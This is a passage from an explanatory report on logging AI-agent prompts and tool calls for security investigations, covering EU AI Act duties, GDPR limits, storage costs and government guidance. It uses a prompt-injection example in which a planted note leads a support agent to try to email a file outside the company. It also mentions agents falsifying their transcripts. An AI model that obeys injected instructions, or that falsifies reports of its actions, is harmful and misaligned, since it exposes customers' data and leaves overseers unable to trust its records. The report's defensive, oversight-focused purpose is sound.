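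aai-institute's engineering guide *Record-Keeping* suggests logging details of each use of the model so that a provider can identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. On that reading, the provider would probably need the CV or a reference to it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI share the work. For instance, a log might show that a recruiter accepted the agent's ranking, but not whether she had a real chance to question it. Courts and regulators do not have to follow the paper's interpretation.

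No company has to comply with these duties yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), the delay gives time to put the necessary standards and support in place.

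Under Article 111, the duties generally don't cover a system that was already on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. A vendor that redesigns its agent every few months may therefore not benefit from this grace period for long. The amendment clarifies who can use the grace period, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

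### Company agents outside the duties

Most agents in the retailer's offices are probably not high-risk. The stand-alone category covers fields such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and migration. A support agent that summarises complaints falls outside these fields, as does a coding agent that edits the company's website. The AI Act would not require the retailer to keep a record of the refused email.

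A new use can make a system high-risk. If the retailer used the support agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be assessing their credit. An AI system that a manager used to score employees from their prompts could also be high-risk, because the employment category includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance.

A provider may also conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it works in a listed field, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider must still register the system in an EU database. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the European Commission has issued only draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Borderline cases may therefore remain uncertain for some time.

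### What data-protection law limits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not an agent is high-risk. It covers personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. The support agent's prompts contain a lot of personal data, such as the customer's name and address in the complaint. The employee may also mention in the same conversation that she is leaving early for a hospital appointment, and the GDPR gives health information extra protection.

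The GDPR allows a company to collect personal data only for a stated purpose and bars it from reusing the data for an incompatible one. It accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as necessary and proportionate. The retailer could therefore argue that it needs prompts to find injected instructions. That argument would not justify a manager reading the prompts to see who works slowly.

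Minimisation is the harder requirement for a SOC. The company may keep only the data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. Almost none of the retailer's 100,000 daily prompts will matter to an investigation, which is a good argument against keeping them all. But the SOC doesn't know in advance which prompt will matter, and the planted note looked like an ordinary complaint for a month. A short retention period with restricted access is easier to defend than keeping prompts indefinitely.

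The retailer has to restrict who can read the captured text, perhaps by letting analysts search metadata freely but requiring an incident number and a second person's approval to open a prompt. Customers and employees also have a right to a copy of their own data. If a customer asks for hers, the retailer may have to search the captured prompts as well as the complaints system. She can also ask the retailer to delete her data, though the GDPR has exceptions for data needed for legal duties or legal claims.

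These rules may change before the AI Act's logging duties begin. Freshfields expects the EU to agree on a separate data and cybersecurity package in the first half of 2027.

A prompt can be sensitive even if it contains no personal data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list prompts, company documents and API keys among the information that makes agent systems attractive to attackers, and a log that copies all three is attractive for the same reason.

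### Full text, redacted text, hashes or metadata

The retailer can record the support agent's texts in four main ways. In each case, we assume it also keeps the employee's ID, the times, the tool's name, the policy decision and the passage identifiers.

| Question | Full text | Redacted text | Hashes | Metadata only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the planted note say? | In the log | In the log, without names and addresses | Only in the vector store, but the hash shows whether that copy has changed | Only in the vector store, if nobody has changed or deleted it |
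| Where would the file have gone? | The full address | The domain, if redaction leaves it | A match only for an address the analyst already suspects | Unknown |
| Which other requests retrieved the note? | A text search finds them | A text search usually finds them | A search finds them if the runtime hashed each passage separately | The passage identifier finds them |
| Did an agent paste a customer's file into an email? | The email's text shows it | Perhaps, but the customer's details may be gone | Only if the pasted text matches exactly | An unusually long message may suggest it |
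| What would a thief get from the log? | Customer data, staff conversations and secrets | Whatever the redaction missed | Short values that are easy to guess | Names, times and working habits |

Metadata does as well as it does in this comparison only because the note is still in the vector store and the runtime recorded its identifier. If the instruction had been on a web page that the attacker later changed, no copy would remain. Claude Code's defaults omit prompts and tool arguments, so a SOC that keeps them has roughly what the last column shows.

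Redaction can be more useful if it always replaces a given value with the same placeholder. If the outside address always becomes `EMAIL-7731`, an analyst can find every request that mentions it without seeing the address. The retailer could keep the list of placeholders separately and look up the address during an investigation. Under the GDPR, the redacted text is still personal data for anyone who can reverse the replacement.

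Redaction also misses some sensitive data. A tool with the same detectors as Cisco's filter would leave passwords in the log. If a tool removes too much before storage, on the other hand, nobody can recover the original. The retailer could redact only the analysts' ordinary view and keep the original under tighter control, but it would still hold all the sensitive data.

### What six months of records would cost

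Suppose the retailer has 2,000 staff who each send 50 prompts a day, and each prompt produces 12 events across the runtime, gateway, vector store, tools and policy engine. That makes 2,000 × 50 × 12 = 1.2 million events a day.

An event that holds only metadata might take 1 KB, and one with captured text might average 40 KB. Storing 183 days of events would take about 220 GB with metadata alone and about 8.8 TB with text included, so the text accounts for nearly all of the storage.

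To compare the options, suppose the SIEM charges $2 for each GB it receives and keeps the data for six months, while a cheap archive charges $0.10 per GB for the same period. Both prices are invented, so the differences between the rows matter more than the totals.

| Option | Data kept | Cost for six months | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the SIEM | 8.8 TB | $17,600 | Nothing |
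| One request in ten, in full, in the SIEM | 880 GB | $1,800 | All records of the other nine |
| Metadata in the SIEM, text in the archive | 220 GB and 8.6 TB | $1,300 | Alerts and quick searches on the text |
| The same, but with text for only 30 days | 220 GB and 1.4 TB | $580 | The text of older requests |
| Metadata only | 220 GB | $440 | All the text |

At these prices, archiving every text costs less than putting a tenth of the requests in the SIEM, and is far more useful after an attack. If the retailer keeps a random tenth of its requests, it has a 90% chance of having no record of the one behind a stolen file. Sampling works well for measuring average cost or speed, because 10,000 out of 100,000 requests is still a large sample.

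The loss is worse if each product makes its own sampling decision. If the runtime, gateway and tool server each independently keep a random tenth of the day's 100,000 requests, an analyst could follow only about 100 requests through all three products. If the products shared one decision, the analyst could follow 10,000.

The main drawback of an archive is that it slows investigations. If the archive is organised by trace ID, an analyst can use the trace ID from the refused email to fetch one prompt. Finding every other prompt that contains the outside address means reading all 8.6 TB, which takes about 24 hours at 100 MB a second. A detector could still check each text for injected instructions on its way to the archive, but a new rule would not find old attacks until somebody searched the whole archive.

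The retailer can also save space without losing evidence by storing each version of its standing instructions once and giving each event a reference to the right version. If those instructions made up 69% of its 8.6 TB of text, the same as their share of input tokens among Datadog's customers, this would leave about 2.7 TB.

Deleting text after 30 days is cheap and easier to justify under the GDPR, but some investigations require older records. OpenAI's first warning sign came about 55 days before it contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. An IBM report on the cost of data breaches, cited by Help Net Security, has a separate category for breaches lasting more than 200 days, and six months of logs would not cover the start of one.

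Many companies already discard most of their logs. In a survey of more than 450 IT leaders, reported in Dynatrace's *AI is rewriting the rules of modern log management* (2026), half estimated that they discard or never collect logs, and that they lose 86% on average. Average spending on logging was $2.5 million a year. Dynatrace sells log management. The estimates cover all of a company's logs, so they don't show how much AI telemetry is missing.

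### Surveys on visibility and failed rules

In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 24% of security leaders called lack of visibility their biggest barrier. The main survey had 444 respondents, but only 69 executives answered this question, so the 24% is about 17 people. The next most common answer got 16%, or about 11 people, and with a sample this small, the difference could easily be chance. Horizon3.ai, a security company, sponsored the report.

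The main survey also asked practitioners, and their most common answer was a lack of skilled staff. Crowley suggests that the two answers describe one problem, since a SOC without enough people can't connect all its systems to the SIEM. That is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it.

The report also claims that SOCs which put all their data into the SIEM are happier with their technology, scoring 2.76 against 2.14 for less capable SOCs. Elsewhere it gives the same two scores for SOCs with and without skilled staff. It is unclear which comparison the scores describe, so they are poor evidence for collecting everything.

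Crowley's report covers the AI tools that SOCs use themselves, not how well SOCs monitor AI components. It reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. Separately, 16% said their SOC's monitoring fully covers industrial equipment and smart devices. A similar question about agents and gateways would have been more relevant here.

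Picus attributed half of rule failures to log collection problems, based on its 2025 attack simulations. The Hacker News' *Why SIEM Rules Fail and How to Fix Them* (2025) lists missing log sources, badly configured collection software and wrong settings among these problems. The newer results in eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* are different.

| Picus result | 2025 | 2026 |
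|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks that left a log | 54% | 58% |
| Simulated attacks that raised an alert | 14% | 14% |
| Rule failures due to log collection | 50% | 41% |
| Rule failures due to performance | 24% | 49% |

In 2026, about 44 of every 100 simulated attacks left a log but raised no alert, and another 42 left no log. Better collection would help with the 42, but catching the attacks that were logged without an alert required rules that worked. The last two rows are shares of all failures, so the fall in log collection problems doesn't prove that there were fewer of them. The rise in performance problems is still a reason not to send 48 GB of prompt text to the SIEM every day, because more data could slow its rules further.

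Picus Security's *What 338 Million Attack Simulations Reveal About Enterprise Defenses* (2026) covers the latest sample of simulations, which ran on companies' live systems and so were more realistic than laboratory tests. For the 2025 edition, Picus used attacks that its own customers had simulated, and these companies may differ from those that never test their defences. Picus also benefits when the results show that companies need more testing. The published results don't report separate figures for AI components, so they can't show how often a rule for agents fails.

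### What governments advise companies to log

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for much more than a typical SIEM collects. Their guidance on agents recommends monitoring prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. They also recommend that logs show which information an agent retrieved, what its tools returned, and any change to its identity or permissions. For the refused email, this would include the planted note, the attempted call and the employee's request.

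Under the guidance, agents should also have no write access to the logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them. Several independent monitoring systems should check agents' reports against system logs, which could expose falsified transcripts like those in the OpenAI case.

A later notice, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued alone, repeats the advice to log actions and outcomes. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum* also advises logging error messages from failed tool calls, and recommends closely monitoring any agent that must not delete emails or audit logs.

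The American draft covers agents in less detail but outside suppliers in more. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises companies that use other companies' AI services to log requests, responses, metadata and relevant metrics. It also recommends recording the settings in force when a model runs, such as detection thresholds, and logging AI traffic separately so that investigators can tell whether a person or an AI system started an action.

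NIST's draft also covers the SOC's own AI tools. Their logs should include the request, the response and whether the response followed policy. For the same tools, Megas and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive data out of prompts and redacting it while the system runs. A SOC that follows both recommendations would log the redacted request, which may lack the address or password that an investigator later needs.

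Neither document sets a fixed retention period. The joint guidance recommends "storage-efficient logging methods" but doesn't name any. The NIST draft refers to the institute's general catalogue of controls, which lets each organisation choose its own period. Both documents are voluntary, and NIST's was still a draft in August 2026, according to the listing for Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026). For the support agent, which is outside the AI Act's logging duties, the retailer would therefore have to set its own period and be ready to justify it under the GDPR.
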